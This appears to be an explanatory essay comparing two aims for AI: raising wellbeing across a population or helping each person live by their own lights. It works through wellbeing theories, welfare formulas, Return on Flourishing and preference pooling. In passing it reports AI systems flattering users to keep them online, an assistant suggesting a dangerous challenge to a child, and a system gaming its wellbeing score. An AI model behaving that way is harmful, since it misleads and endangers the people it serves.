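# Should AI Raise Wellbeing Across a Population or Help Each Person Live Well by Their Own Lights?

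## What the two aims are and how they differ

A common view is that artificial intelligence (AI) should make people's lives go better, which can mean at least two things. One is that AI systems should raise wellbeing across a whole population, counting everyone equally and using data to find what works. The other is that an AI system should help each person pursue their own idea of a good life, even when the data favour something else. The AI Safety Book's *Happiness*, a section of an online textbook, includes both aims. It suggests using AI to help individuals "achieve happiness themselves", and using AI systems' impartiality and capacity to analyse data to improve wellbeing overall.

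Suppose Mara practises the cello alone for six hours a day. In a survey, she rates her life 6 on a scale from 0 to 10. A model trained on the records of many other people predicts that she would rate it 7 if she stopped. Assume for now that the prediction is right.

A system with the population aim treats that prediction as a reason to get Mara to stop. She would gain one point of life satisfaction for each year the effect lasts. Economists call a one-point gain for one person for one year a WELLBY, and the system counts it the same whoever receives it. If Mara's neighbours love to hear her through the wall, their pleasure counts too, and the system may leave her alone. If the same effort would raise a lonely man's life satisfaction by two points, the system helps him instead. Mara's own view of the cello matters only to the extent that it affects somebody's wellbeing.

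A system with the individual aim starts from what Mara is trying to do with her life. If her main purpose is to play well, the system plans her practice and looks for a better teacher. It can tell her about the predicted 7, since she may want to know. She might decide that a 7 without the cello is not worth having, or she might sell the instrument. The system helps with the next step either way. It takes her neighbours into account if she cares about them.

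Both aims have current advocates. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025), a position paper, proposes social welfare as the core principle for designing socially beneficial learning algorithms. *Positive AI* (2023) describes a growing movement of scholars who want to build measures of wellbeing into AI systems, and argues that these systems should optimise wellbeing. On the other side, *Positive Alignment* (2026), by Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, calls for AI that supports human flourishing in a "user-authored" way. The group, which includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, warns against treating wellbeing as a single objective to maximise, because people are supposed to shape their own lives.

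### Three theories of wellbeing

Wellbeing is how well a life goes for the person who lives it, which is different from how morally good the life is. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* explains, calling a gift to charity morally good leaves open whether giving it was good for the giver. The definition does not settle what makes a life go well, and philosophers usually sort the answers into three families.

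Hedonists hold that wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, the best-known hedonist, measured a pleasure mainly by its duration and intensity. A hedonist would want to know how Mara's six hours actually feel, and would treat her overall rating of 6 as indirect evidence at most. The standard objections are thought experiments. In one, a soul awaiting birth may choose between eighty years of a rich human life and the life of an oyster, which feels one very faint pleasure for as long as the soul likes. If only duration and intensity matter, a long enough oyster life must be better, but many people would refuse it at any length. In another, Robert Nozick (1974) imagined a machine that would give people any experiences they wanted, such as writing a great novel, without their knowing that none of it was real. Nozick thought that plugging in for life would be a mistake,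 since people want to do things and not only to have the experience of doing them. Neither case is decisive. Some people would choose the oyster's life, and a hedonist can reply to Nozick that valuing real achievement is a useful habit of mind, because those who chase pleasure directly tend to get less of it.

Desire theorists hold that wellbeing consists in getting what one wants. Their view owes its popularity to welfare economics, because feelings are hard to measure and compare, whereas economists can observe choices and infer preferences from them. The view can also explain what is wrong with the machine, since Mara wants to play the cello, not to hallucinate that she is playing it. But simply counting satisfied desires implies that some addictions are good for the addict. Derek Parfit described a drug that gives no pleasure but produces a strong desire for more every morning, which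 the addict can always satisfy for free. One revision of the theory gives priority to desires about the shape of a whole life. But an orphan who grew up in a monastery might choose to stay there with no conception of life as a cook or a gardener. Another revision therefore appeals to what a person would want if fully informed. John Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count blades of grass. Some philosophers accept that this would be the best life for her, while others conclude that the theory is wrong. Each revision also moves the theory further from anything Mara has said or done, which is a problem for an AI system that has only her words and actions to go on.

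Objective list theorists hold that some things are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. The usual examples are knowledge and friendship, and many lists add achievement. Mara does well on achievement and perhaps badly on friendship, so whether the cello is good for her overall depends on how much weight each gets. Critics find the approach elitist. One reply is a hybrid theory, on which these things benefit a person only when she also enjoys or wants them. Another is to add autonomy to the list, so that running one's own life counts as a good in itself.

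A 0 to 10 rating of one's life is not the same as wellbeing under any of these theories. Choosing a theory also doesn't settle what an AI system may do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone could hold a highly élitist view of wellbeing and also support a strict ban on interfering in other people's lives.

### Other terms in the debate

Flourishing is wellbeing made up of several goods, not only feeling good. Laukkonen and colleagues list physical and mental health, life satisfaction, meaning, character and close relationships, and add that the mix varies with culture and circumstance. The psychologist Martin Seligman's PERMA list consists of positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and achievement. The Gradient's *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing*, an essay for AI builders, surveys such lists and concludes that builders can work with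 imperfect ones, since some people have flourished even though humanity has never agreed on a theory of wellbeing.

A conception of the good life is a person's own view of what makes their life worth living. It may be a worked-out creed, but for most people it is a loose set of commitments that they would struggle to write down. For Mara, the cello is one of the most important of these. Autonomy means directing one's life by values and reasons that one endorses. A person can be free from interference and still fall short of autonomy, as Mara would if she practised only to quiet a fear of her father that she wishes she didn't have.

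Impartiality gives equal weight to equal interests, whoever has them. Aggregation combines different people's gains and losses into one total. If Mara gains 1 point when she stops playing and three neighbours who enjoy her playing lose 0.2 each, the total rises by 0.4; with ten such neighbours, it falls by 1. A person can be impartial without aggregating, for instance by tossing a coin between two claimants or by always helping whoever is worst off. Utilitarianism combines impartiality and aggregation, and adds that the right act or policy is the one that produces the most total wellbeing and that morality requires nothing else. A health ministry can add up benefits when it plans a vaccination programme without being utilitarian about everything.

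These ideas are much older than computers. In the fourth century BC, Aristotle argued that the highest human good is *eudaimonia*, or living well, which lies in exercising reason in accordance with the virtues. He meant this to apply to human beings in general, whatever a particular person might prefer. In 1725, Francis Hutcheson judged actions by whether they produced the greatest happiness for the greatest number, and later in the century Bentham based a programme for law and government on that principle. John Stuart Mill kept the general happiness as his ultimate standard, but in *On Liberty* (1859) he also counted individuality, a person's own choice of how to live, as an element of wellbeing and made it part of his case for leaving people free. Advocates of either aim can therefore draw on Mill.

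### How an AI system gets an aim

The most direct way to give a system an aim is to write it as a formula. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) notes that programmers build many AI systems to maximise an explicit objective function, a rule that assigns a score to each outcome. The software then searches for actions that score well. On a video site, the score might be minutes watched. For the population aim, it would be some function of everyone's wellbeing, and researchers have built small parts of such a function. The AI Safety Book describes a model that learned from human ratings to score how pleasant or unpleasant a written scenario is. In the book's example, touching a coin to the exposed prongs of a plugged-in charger scores −6. Amazon's voice assistant Alexa once suggested this to a ten-year-old girl who had asked for a challenge, and a system that checked the score could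 have suggested something else. Designers can also keep a system's ordinary objective and subtract a penalty from the score of any action whose predicted effect on wellbeing falls below a threshold.

Chatbots get their aims less directly, because nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer. Developers first train a language model to continue text, then ask people to rank several answers to the same request. A second model learns to predict those rankings, and further training pushes the chatbot towards answers that the second model scores highly. Laukkonen and colleagues observe that this method does not favour any system of values. It reinforces whatever the raters prefer, and what people prefer in a single answer may not help them flourish. If raters prefer answers that praise their music, the chatbot will probably praise Mara's too.

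Some companies also write out the behaviour they want. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* outlines an early version of the company's method, in which a model criticised and revised its own answers using written principles, and feedback from an AI model then replaced human feedback in the next phase. Anthropic's later document of the same name, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), has a central role in training. It instructs the model to give weight to a user's long-term flourishing while respecting the user's right to decide matters within their own life, and to avoid imposing its own notion of what is good for them. This would seem to let the model remark on Mara's solitary hours but not campaign against them.

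OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes benefiting humanity as the company's own goal and "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". The models should follow a ranked chain of instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. A company's aim can thus differ from its system's aim. A company might hope to raise everybody's wellbeing by supplying assistants that each serve one person and never calculate total wellbeing.

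Korinek and Balwit identify three points at which an aim can go wrong, whatever the method: working out the goal, conveying it to the system, and getting the system to act on it correctly. Mara may not know whether she wants to become a soloist or simply to have those hours to herself. Even if she knows, "help me practise" conveys little of it, and a system that has the right goal may still draw up a schedule that injures her wrist. A planner trying to raise wellbeing across a population faces the same three problems.

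### Whose wellbeing counts, and who defines it

Korinek and Balwit distinguish direct alignment, in which an AI system pursues its operator's goals whatever the effect on others, from social alignment, in which it takes into account the welfare of everyone it affects. The operator is whoever creates, runs and controls the system. In their example, a developer builds a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network, finds that it sharply increases political polarisation, and keeps using it. The model achieves the developer's goal but harms other people. When Mara uses a company's app, the operator may be the company, so a directly aligned system does not necessarily pursue her goals.

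That distinction concerns whose wellbeing counts. Who decides what wellbeing is remains a separate question. Either answer to the first question can be combined with either answer to the second, so there are four possible aims rather than two.

| | Each person defines their own wellbeing | Someone else defines it |
|---|---|---|
| One person counts | A loyal assistant: Mara wants to play better, so the system helps her practise | A coach with a fixed idea of health: the system presses Mara to practise less and see more people |
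| Everyone counts | Pooled preferences: Mara's wish to play goes into a total with her neighbours' wishes, all at equal weight | An index of public happiness: officials choose the measure, and the system favours whatever raises it, possibly including less cello |

The usual debate compares an AI that raises an index of public happiness with an assistant loyal to its user. These differ both in whose interests count and in who defines a person's good. Someone who prefers the assistant may object to having strangers' interests weighed against her own, or only to an official defining her good for her. An AI that pooled everyone's preferences would meet only the second objection, since it would still weigh strangers' interests against hers. An AI coach would meet only the first, since it would consider her interests alone but let an expert define her good.

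The columns of the table differ by degree. Standard 7010 of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which recommends how to assess the effects of AI on human wellbeing, uses a definition set almost wholly by others. The Happiness Alliance, whose executive director chaired the working group behind the standard, quotes that definition as continuous physical, mental and social flourishing of individuals, communities and populations, with their economic needs met "within a thriving ecological environment". Mara may never have thought of her life in those terms. A public index built on the 0 to 10 question leaves more to her, because she decides what counts as being satisfied, although somebody else chose to ask about satisfaction.

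Which of the two aims a coach serves can also depend on whether Mara hired it. Laukkonen and colleagues call it "consented guidance" when a user authorises a system to hold her everyday actions to her own deeper goals, and "technocratic imposition" when someone else sets or enforces those goals for her. A daily message telling Mara to put down the bow after four hours could be either, depending on whether she asked for it.

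## How an AI system would raise wellbeing across a population

Suppose a town council has money for one new programme and asks an AI system which option would do the most for residents' wellbeing. The system and the people who run it would have to take six steps:

1. Choose a target, for example residents' ratings of their own lives from 0 to 10.
2. Collect data on how residents are doing and on what happened to similar people elsewhere.
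3. Predict how each option would change the target for each group of residents, compared with leaving things as they are.
4. Combine the predicted changes into one score for each option.
5. Act, either by recommending an option or by carrying it out.
6. Measure the target again and correct the predictions.

A council could do all of this without AI. Machine learning would probably help most with the third step, because a model can search far more records than a team of analysts can. The Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, wants governments to use AI this way for policy in general. According to The National's *AI must be at heart of intelligence operations, says Tony Blair* (2026), the institute recommends simulation tools at the centre of government, so that leaders can test a decision's probable consequences before committing to it. The proposal concerns wellbeing only if somebody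 chooses wellbeing as the target, and a government could choose tax receipts instead.

The institute would leave decisions to politicians. A council can refuse a recommended programme that looks wrong, but if the system runs the programme itself and adjusts payments or messages every day, the council may not learn of a mistake until the next survey.

### Choosing the target

Nozick's experience machine, which simulates a life that the user believes is real, is a good test of any measure of wellbeing that an AI system might target. If the target is pleasant feeling and the system could offer the machine cheaply to everyone in town, it should plug everyone in. Targeting life satisfaction instead doesn't avoid this result, because people's ratings of their lives depend on what they believe, which the machine controls. A resident who falsely believes that she has written a great novel would presumably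 rate her life a 9.

Under a target based on desires, life in the machine would score lower because her novel is unwritten. But if the system asks her whether her desires are satisfied, she will say they are. To distinguish life in the machine from a good life, the system needs information from outside her head, such as whether the book exists and whether her friends have seen her this year.

Those who think an AI should aim at good feelings can reply to Nozick by reversing the choice. Suppose you are already enjoying life in his experience machine, and someone offers you a real life in solitary confinement, in a cell full of rats. Most people would presumably stay in the machine. This shows that they would give up reality to escape misery, but they may still value reality, since the same person could also refuse to leave an ordinary life for the machine. A drug that improved everyone's mood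 without side effects is a harder case for Nozick's side, because it need not deceive anybody.

A mild version of the problem already arises with companion chatbots. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) points out that a user's loneliness score can stay the same while she spends fewer hours with the people she loves and has fewer people to call when she is ill. The paper would therefore add records of behaviour to survey answers. This makes the target harder to game, but it also gives the user less say in how it is defined, because someone else has to decide that hours with friends count even if she doesn't miss them.

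### Collecting data and predicting effects

Surveys, the obvious source of data, are slow and expensive. Ruan and colleagues argue that most companies cannot wait for a long study each time they adopt an AI product and need proxies they can track in real time. Their suggestions include healthcare records, workforce data and environmental monitoring.

Some of these proxies are ambiguous. Ruan and colleagues warn that greater use of support services can reflect either worse conditions or better access. A system that counted every visit to a mental health clinic as a sign of distress could improve its score by closing the clinic. Measurement researchers would have to determine whether even the survey answers are good enough for this job.

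The system then has to predict how much better or worse residents would fare with the programme than without it. If life satisfaction in the town is rising anyway, a simple before-and-after comparison counts that rise as an effect of the programme. The system also has to make a separate prediction for each group, because an average can hide losses among the worst-off residents.

### Combining the effects in a town of 1,000

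The town has 1,000 residents, of whom 100 are badly off. The council can afford one of three programmes, and each would change life satisfaction for a year:

- Programme X raises the other 900 residents by 0.2 points each and lowers the 100 by 0.5 each.
- Programme Y raises the 100 by 1.0 each and leaves everyone else as they are.
- Programme Z raises everyone by 0.11.

The simplest social welfare function, the formula that turns many people's wellbeing into one score, is a sum. If ΔWᵢ is the change in wellbeing for person i, the score is

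S = ΔW₁ + ΔW₂ + … + ΔW₁₀₀₀

Programme X scores 900 × 0.2 − 100 × 0.5 = 130 WELLBYs, Y scores 100 and Z scores 110. A system that maximises the plain sum therefore starts X, even though X lowers the wellbeing of the 100 people who were already badly off.

Many people would want the badly off to count for more. The council can give each person a weight, wᵢ, and add up the weighted changes:

S = w₁ΔW₁ + w₂ΔW₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀ΔW₁₀₀₀

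With a weight of 3 for the badly off and 1 for everyone else, X falls to 30, Y rises to 300 and Z comes to 132, so Y is now well ahead.

The council could also forbid serious losses, for example by ruling out any programme that lowers a group's average by more than 0.3 points. This would exclude X, whatever its total. The choice among the remaining programmes would still depend on the weights.

| Rule | X | Y | Z | Choice |
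|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 130 | 100 | 110 | X |
| Triple weight for the badly off | 30 | 300 | 132 | Y |
| Plain sum, no group may lose more than 0.3 | not allowed | 100 | 110 | Z |
| Triple weight, no group may lose more than 0.3 | not allowed | 300 | 132 | Y |

The predictions are the same in every row, so better data would not settle the matter. The answer also changes at weights well below 3, since X and Y tie at 1.2 and Y is ahead above that. A council that counts a badly-off resident's gain for even a quarter more than anyone else's would therefore reverse the plain sum's ranking of X and Y. Z, the programme that treats everyone alike, never comes first on the weighted sum alone when the weight is 1 or more. It comes first only when the rule against serious losses has removed X and the weight is below about 1.11.

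Picking a weight for a group by hand looks arbitrary, and economists often use a curve instead:

S = f(W₁) + f(W₂) + … + f(W₁₀₀₀)

Here W is a person's level of wellbeing after the programme, and f rises more and more slowly as W rises, so a point counts for more when it goes to someone at 3 than to someone at 7. Suppose the badly off rate their lives 3, everyone else rates theirs 7, and f is the natural logarithm. The gains over the starting position are then about 7 for X, 29 for Y and 18 for Z. This puts Y first and X last without requiring a definition of who is badly off. Philosophers call the view behind such curves prioritarianism. Choosing a curve is still a moral judgement. The most extreme version counts only the worst-off person's level, and Y again ranks first because it lifts the badly off to 4.

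British official practice also gives future wellbeing less weight, discounting it by 1.5 per cent a year to allow for uncertainty, so a point gained in twenty years counts for about 0.74 of a point today. At this low rate, how long an effect lasts usually matters far more than the discount. If Y's benefits lasted for three years and X's effects for only one, Y would score about 296 against X's 130, and Y would win on the plain sum too. Future people complicate the total further, because raising the birth rate would be an easy way to add WELLBYs. One way to prevent this is to count WELLBYs per person born.

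None of these formulas explains why gains to some people should ever make up for losses to others. The argument from impartiality is meant to show why they should.

### Bringing in costs

The example so far has assumed that the three programmes cost the same. To compare programmes with different costs, officials need to put a monetary value on wellbeing. The UK Treasury's 2021 guidance on wellbeing in appraisal values one WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, within a range from £10,000 to £16,000. At the central value, programme X is worth £1.69 million and programme Y £1.3 million. If X costs £500,000 and Y costs £250,000, X still has the higher net value, at £1.19 million compared with £1.05 million for Y.

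Ruan and colleagues propose a ratio, which they call Return on Flourishing (RoF) by analogy with return on investment:

RoF = ΔF / C

ΔF is the change in flourishing that an intervention causes, and C is the resources that go into it. If flourishing is measured in WELLBYs, X produces 0.26 WELLBYs per £1,000 and Y produces 0.40. Y therefore has the higher ratio of ΔF to C, but X has the higher value after costs. Y is the better choice only if the council could use the £250,000 left over to buy more than 30 WELLBYs elsewhere.

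### Return on Flourishing

Ruan and Teubner work at Harvard's Human Flourishing Program, and Bremen at the consultancy WTW. They object to WELLBYs because a single rating of life satisfaction can hide damage to one part of a life. An employee might rate her life exactly as before because her pay has gone up and her friendships at work have gone. Their own measure describes each person (or organisation) i by six scores, which together form what they call a flourishing state vector:

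Fᵢ = f(physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual, planetary)

Spiritual wellbeing covers meaning, purpose and hope, whether or not a person is religious. Planetary wellbeing covers the condition of the ecosystems that sustain human and non-human life. The planetary score goes beyond wellbeing in the ordinary sense, since the health of a forest is not a fact about how well someone's life is going.

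The paper then adds people up, with a weight ωᵢ for each:

F = ω₁F₁ + ω₂F₂ + … + ω_N F_N

These weights account for inequality, as the triple weight does in the town. They set how much a badly-off person's gain counts relative to a well-off person's. In an expanded form of the equation, the paper uses the same letter for a second set of weights, one for each of the six dimensions, which add up to 1. These set how much friendship, for example, counts relative to money. Ruan and colleagues have not calibrated the weights against data, and they want public deliberation to settle them.

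A weighted sum still lets a large gain in one dimension cancel a loss in another. One remedy is to use a geometric mean instead. Ruan and colleagues point to the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which tests 28 AI models' answers on seven dimensions and combines each model's scores this way. A model that scores 90 on one dimension and 10 on another has an ordinary average of 50 but a geometric mean of only 30, so a high score on finance can't make up for a low score on relationships.

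Ruan and colleagues mainly rely on conditions outside the formula. An organisation should ordinarily approve or expand an AI system only if the total return is positive compared with what would have happened otherwise and the system does at least as well as any feasible alternative. No dimension may fall below a threshold agreed in advance, and no group that the system substantially affects may suffer an unacceptable loss. The result must also hold under other reasonable weights, measures, time horizons and assumptions about what caused the change.

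Programme X would probably fail the condition about groups. Its total is positive for any weight on the badly off below 3.6, so a council that looked only for a positive return might well approve it. Approval therefore depends heavily on the thresholds, and an organisation that set them low enough could approve almost anything with a positive total. Ruan and colleagues say that the organisation deploying the system should not set them alone.

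They illustrate the procedure with an imaginary service company that introduces generative AI into about 2,000 jobs. Some business units get the system first, and those that get it later serve as a comparison group over twelve months. In this scenario, output rises by 15 per cent and errors fall by 12 per cent, but the affected workers lose autonomy, financial security, contact with their teams and meaning in their work. An ordinary business case might count this as a success. Under RoF, the company would have to redesign the system, for example by guaranteeing retraining or sharing the gains through better pay, and then test it again. The numbers are invented, and nobody has yet shown that the method would lead a real company to a better decision.

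The paper goes further when it turns to what AI systems themselves should maximise. In place of an objective Π, such as profit or engagement, it proposes

R = αΠ + βF

where α and β set the importance of the ordinary objective and of flourishing. Ruan and colleagues write that β should approach 1 as advanced AI makes goods abundant, so that flourishing becomes the dominant aim. This follows only if α becomes small as well. The formula also permits the trade that their safeguards are supposed to prevent. If α and β are equal, a system that raises profit by 10 units and lowers flourishing by 4 has improved its score by 6. A designer would have to build in the thresholds as separate limits on what the system may do.

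Ruan and colleagues have not run a field trial, and they do not claim that RoF is ready to operate on its own as a reward function, the score that an AI system learns to maximise in training. They describe it as an aid to human decisions. This makes their practical proposal closer to the Treasury's than a reader might expect from the equation for R.

### Wellbeing tests for AI products and public money

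Under IEEE Standard 7010, developers assess how a system affects people's wellbeing without making wellbeing the system's objective. Havrda and Rakova (2020), in *Enhanced well-being assessment*, describe a cycle of four activities. Developers first analyse the likely effects with the help of users and other affected people. They then choose a dashboard of wellbeing indicators, plan and carry out data collection, and use the results to improve the system. The cycle repeats after release because some effects will be unexpected.

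Havrda and Rakova apply their extended version to an imaginary company developing an assistant for parents that suggests games, stories and online content for their children. The company hopes to help disadvantaged families in particular, but worries that parents will spend less time with their children or that children will become addicted to the screen. It brings in parents, nurseries, local government and civil society groups to identify effects and revisit the measures regularly. The choice of indicators matters a good deal here because a measure of time spent with the assistant could not distinguish a family reading together from a child alone with a tablet.

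A dashboard largely avoids the problem of weights, because it can show several effects side by side without adding them up. Somebody still has to decide whether better reading is worth less time with a parent, but unlike with a single score, that person can see what the children are giving up. Havrda and Rakova also warn that people tend to game metrics, and they propose the assessment as a supplement to other safeguards.

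In *Rethinking EU AI policy*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2026) propose that EU policymakers require AI companies seeking a new or extended subsidy to predict measurable benefits for public happiness, and then hold the companies to those predictions. *Royal Society Open Science* accepted the full paper, *Optimising for happiness in EU technology policy* (2026), in August 2026 after peer review.

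"Subsidy" here includes tax breaks and direct funding, but also privileged access to land, water, electricity and data, and the weakening of laws that would restrict the industry. In Computer Weekly's *The public deserves socially beneficial technology in return for its AI investment*, Wachter argues that the public is in effect a shareholder but receives little in return. She says that governments justify their support by citing growth and competitiveness without asking what harm deregulation does, for instance through discrimination or damage to health. The benefits of economic growth can also go to a few people while everyone bears the risks.

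Wachter and colleagues draw on psychological research to choose three sources of happiness as the target: autonomy, relatedness (lasting bonds with other people and with nature) and competence (being able to meet challenges and bring about what one wants). They argue that current AI can damage all three, since chatbots that imitate empathy may replace human company, generative AI may erode students' skills, and systems that flatter people may keep them online. These sources are also a better target than pleasant feeling, because a companion that cheers up a user while isolating her would score well on pleasant feeling but badly on relatedness.

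Suppose a company promises that a subsidised tutoring chatbot will raise students' sense of competence within a year. Scores might rise because schools hired more teachers, or because the students who signed up were already confident. To hold the company to its prediction, an authority would need to compare users with similar students who don't have the chatbot, and to penalise failure, for example by requiring repayment of the subsidy. It would also have to count effects on people who don't use the chatbot. Wachter cites reports from Ireland, which is building AI data centres and where demand for electricity and water already exceeds supply and residents face higher prices. If a subsidised chatbot slightly benefited millions of people elsewhere, an authority that simply added up gains and losses could approve it despite the residents' losses, for the same reason that it would approve programme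 X.

Carnegie UK, an independent British foundation, wants governments across the UK to make collective wellbeing their main approach to governing AI. *Governing AI for Collective Wellbeing* (2026), a notice from the health library TRFT Library and Knowledge Service, describes this as the aim of the foundation's report, which pays particular attention to AI in the public sector. Carnegie UK divides collective wellbeing into social, economic, environmental and democratic wellbeing. Democratic wellbeing means that everyone has a voice in decisions that affect them, which limits how a government could pursue the other three. An AI system that ran a town's programmes without consulting anybody would damage democratic wellbeing while trying to raise the rest.

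The foundation also measures wellbeing every year with its Life in the UK index, which it bases on what people say about their lives. Carnegie UK's *UK wellbeing falls as living standards decline and discrimination rises* (2026) reports that social and economic wellbeing fell over the past year, while environmental and democratic wellbeing failed to improve. A government could use an index like this for the sixth step, measuring again. It would show that life had got worse, but not whether an AI system had contributed.

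### Pooled preferences

A chatbot trained on many people's ratings already serves a whole population without any measure of wellbeing. The raters disagree, but they are training one model, so the training must combine their preferences by some rule, even if nobody chose it.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, work out what the rule is. They describe each answer by a list of features, such as how blunt and how long it is, and each person n by a list of weights θₙ, which says how much that person likes each feature. They then sum up everything a model does in a list called its impact, ψ, which records how much more or less of each feature the model delivers than one that chose between the answers at random. A person's welfare from the model is the two lists multiplied item by item and added up:

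Uₙ = θₙ · ψ

Suppose a music-teaching model gives answers that are 2 units blunter and 1 unit shorter. Mara, the cellist, likes blunt criticism (weight +1) and mildly dislikes long answers (−0.5), so her welfare is 2 × 1 + (−1) × (−0.5) = 2.5. Her neighbour dislikes bluntness as much as Mara likes it and shares her view of length, so his welfare is −1.5, which is worse than he would get from a model that picked its answers at random.

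The main result about ordinary training is that a model trained on pooled ratings affects people, on average, as if it picked a rater at random for each question and did what that rater would do. This holds if people's preferences fit such lists of weights, training has settled, and users ask the same mix of questions as the raters saw. In the simplest case, with one repeated question on which 70 per cent of ratings favour the blunt answer, the model gives that answer 70 per cent of the time.

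This rule is more like voting than adding up WELLBYs. Suppose the town's residents rate programme X against programme Y, and each prefers the one that is better for them. X gets 90 per cent of the ratings, and a model trained on them recommends X nine times out of ten. If X lowered the badly off by 2.5 points each instead of 0.5, its total effect would drop from +130 to −70 WELLBYs, but the ratings would stay the same. How strongly people feel can make some difference in practice, because a rater with a weak preference may waver while one with a strong preference picks the same side every time. Once a rater is fully consistent, though, a stronger preference has no further effect on the ratings. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a rule that follows a randomly chosen person can in the worst case achieve almost none of the possible welfare. This can happen when a small group cares intensely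 about something and a large majority mildly prefers the opposite.

Under this rule, though, nobody can gain by lying about what they want, because the system follows one randomly chosen person's choice. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the same is true of a wider family of rules, in which people vote on each question separately. If the system instead added up how strongly people said they felt, each resident would have a reason to exaggerate. Designers thus face a conflict between taking the strength of preferences into account and keeping people honest about them.

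A designer who wants to protect minorities can maximise total welfare while giving everyone a floor, bₙ:

maximise w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + w_N U_N, subject to Uₙ ≥ bₙ for every person n

A floor of zero means that nobody may do worse than under a model that chooses at random. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that such a floor has the same effect as giving extra weight to exactly those people who would otherwise fall below it. In the town example, if the council can split its budget between programmes and the effects shrink in proportion, maximising the plain sum puts all the money into X. If the council also requires that the badly off not end up worse off on average, the best split is two-thirds X and one-third Y. This produces 120 WELLBYs, 10 fewer than X alone. The requirement has the same effect as raising the weight on the badly off from 1 to 1.2, the point at which X and Y tie.

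Wojtowicz and colleagues tested these rules on people's recorded choices in four domains: who should receive a kidney, where a charity should send food, which of two chatbot answers is better, and whom a vehicle should spare when somebody will die either way. They estimated each participant's weights from that person's choices and calculated how everyone would fare under each rule.

Ordinary pooled training, the random-person rule and even maximising total welfare each left some of the 2,387 raters in the chatbot data worse off than random answers would have. Welfare floors removed those losses but lowered average welfare, and higher floors lowered it further. Most of that reduction came from a small number of raters whose tastes were hard to accommodate without making everyone else worse off. Counting everyone's welfare equally in a total therefore did not guarantee that everyone gained,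 even in a domain as mild as the style of a chatbot's answers.

On kidneys and food, participants mostly agreed about which considerations counted in an option's favour and differed over how much they counted, but on trolley problems and chatbot answers they often wanted opposite things. In all four domains, the random-person rule lost only a limited part of the best possible total and did not come close to its worst case, because there was no small group with intense preferences facing a mildly opposed majority.

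"Welfare" has a narrow meaning in these results, where a participant counts as harmed when the system decides against their views. People who judged kidney cases were choosing between patients, not reporting on their own lives, so a rule that satisfied every participant could still be bad for the patients. The results also depend on the chosen features. Wojtowicz and colleagues reduced each chatbot answer to 15 dimensions, which they do not claim are enough in practice, and the calculation leaves out anything else a rater cared about.

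Pooled ratings let people say for themselves what they want from a system, but each group's ratings still have to be given some weight. In ordinary training, that weight depends on who is recruited, because a group that supplies few ratings has little influence on the model. Wojtowicz and colleagues leave open who should set the weights instead.

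## The argument from impartiality

The usual case for the population aim starts from impartiality. In outline:

1. Equal wellbeing matters equally, whoever has it.
2. More wellbeing is better than less.
3. So the best AI system is the one that maximises total wellbeing.
4. Machines can be more impartial than people, so AI is well placed to do this.

Most people accept the first two premises, at least where strangers are concerned, but the third doesn't follow from them. A prioritarian council applies the same curve to every resident and prefers more wellbeing to less, yet it picks programme Y, which helps the town's badly-off residents, over programme X, which harms them but produces more total wellbeing. An advocate of the sum could say that the council breaks the first premise by giving a point of wellbeing more weight for someone at 3 than for someone at 7. But if the premise rules out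 that weighting, it already assumes that wellbeing should be added up, which is the point at issue.

For a long time, utilitarians mostly assumed that wellbeing should be added up across people. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, write that John Stuart Mill, Henry Sidgwick and Richard Hare all argued for utilitarianism but took the adding for granted. The economist John Harsanyi gave two arguments for it, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk consider the first compelling ones.

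### An observer with an equal chance of being anyone

Suppose a millionaire says he prefers capitalism to socialism because capitalism has made him rich. In an essay in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), Harsanyi points out that nobody would call this a moral judgement. The man's preference would be a moral judgement if he chose as though he had an equal chance of ending up in any position in society. He would have to imagine having each person's tastes and upbringing as well as their income, so if he imagined being Mara, who loves the cello, he would have to imagine loving it too.

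Harsanyi also assumes that this observer follows expected utility theory, which tells a person to weigh the value of each possible result by its probability. If the n people in a society have utility levels V₁ to Vₙ, the observer has a 1/n chance of getting each level and chooses the society with the highest value of

(V₁ + V₂ + … + Vₙ) / n

This is average utility. As long as the number of people stays the same, the society with the highest average also has the highest total.

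If the town's residents' life satisfaction ratings are their utilities, the observer picks programme X, whose expected gain is 0.13 points, compared with 0.10 for Y and 0.11 for Z. But X carries a one-in-ten chance of being someone who is already badly off and loses another half a point, and a cautious observer might refuse that risk. Harsanyi can allow for this, because utility need not rise evenly with the rating. If it follows the logarithmic curve, the observer picks Y. So the argument supports adding up utilities, but it doesn't show that a council should add up ratings.

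John Rawls used a very similar thought experiment in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and reached a different conclusion. His choosers, behind a "veil of ignorance", use no probabilities and pick the society whose worst-off position is best. Harsanyi thought this rule irrational because someone who followed it in daily life would give up a large and almost certain gain to avoid a small chance of ending up slightly worse off. A defender of Rawls can answer that nobody gets to repeat a gamble on a whole life, so unusual caution makes sense.

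### The aggregation theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, also offered a proof that needs no imaginary observer. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states it for a fixed population and a set of lotteries, each of which gives every possible outcome a probability. It has three conditions:

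- For each person, the ranking of lotteries by how good they are for that person obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
- The overall ranking of lotteries, by how good they are all things considered, obeys the same axioms.
- If one lottery is at least as good as another for every person, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for somebody, it is better overall.

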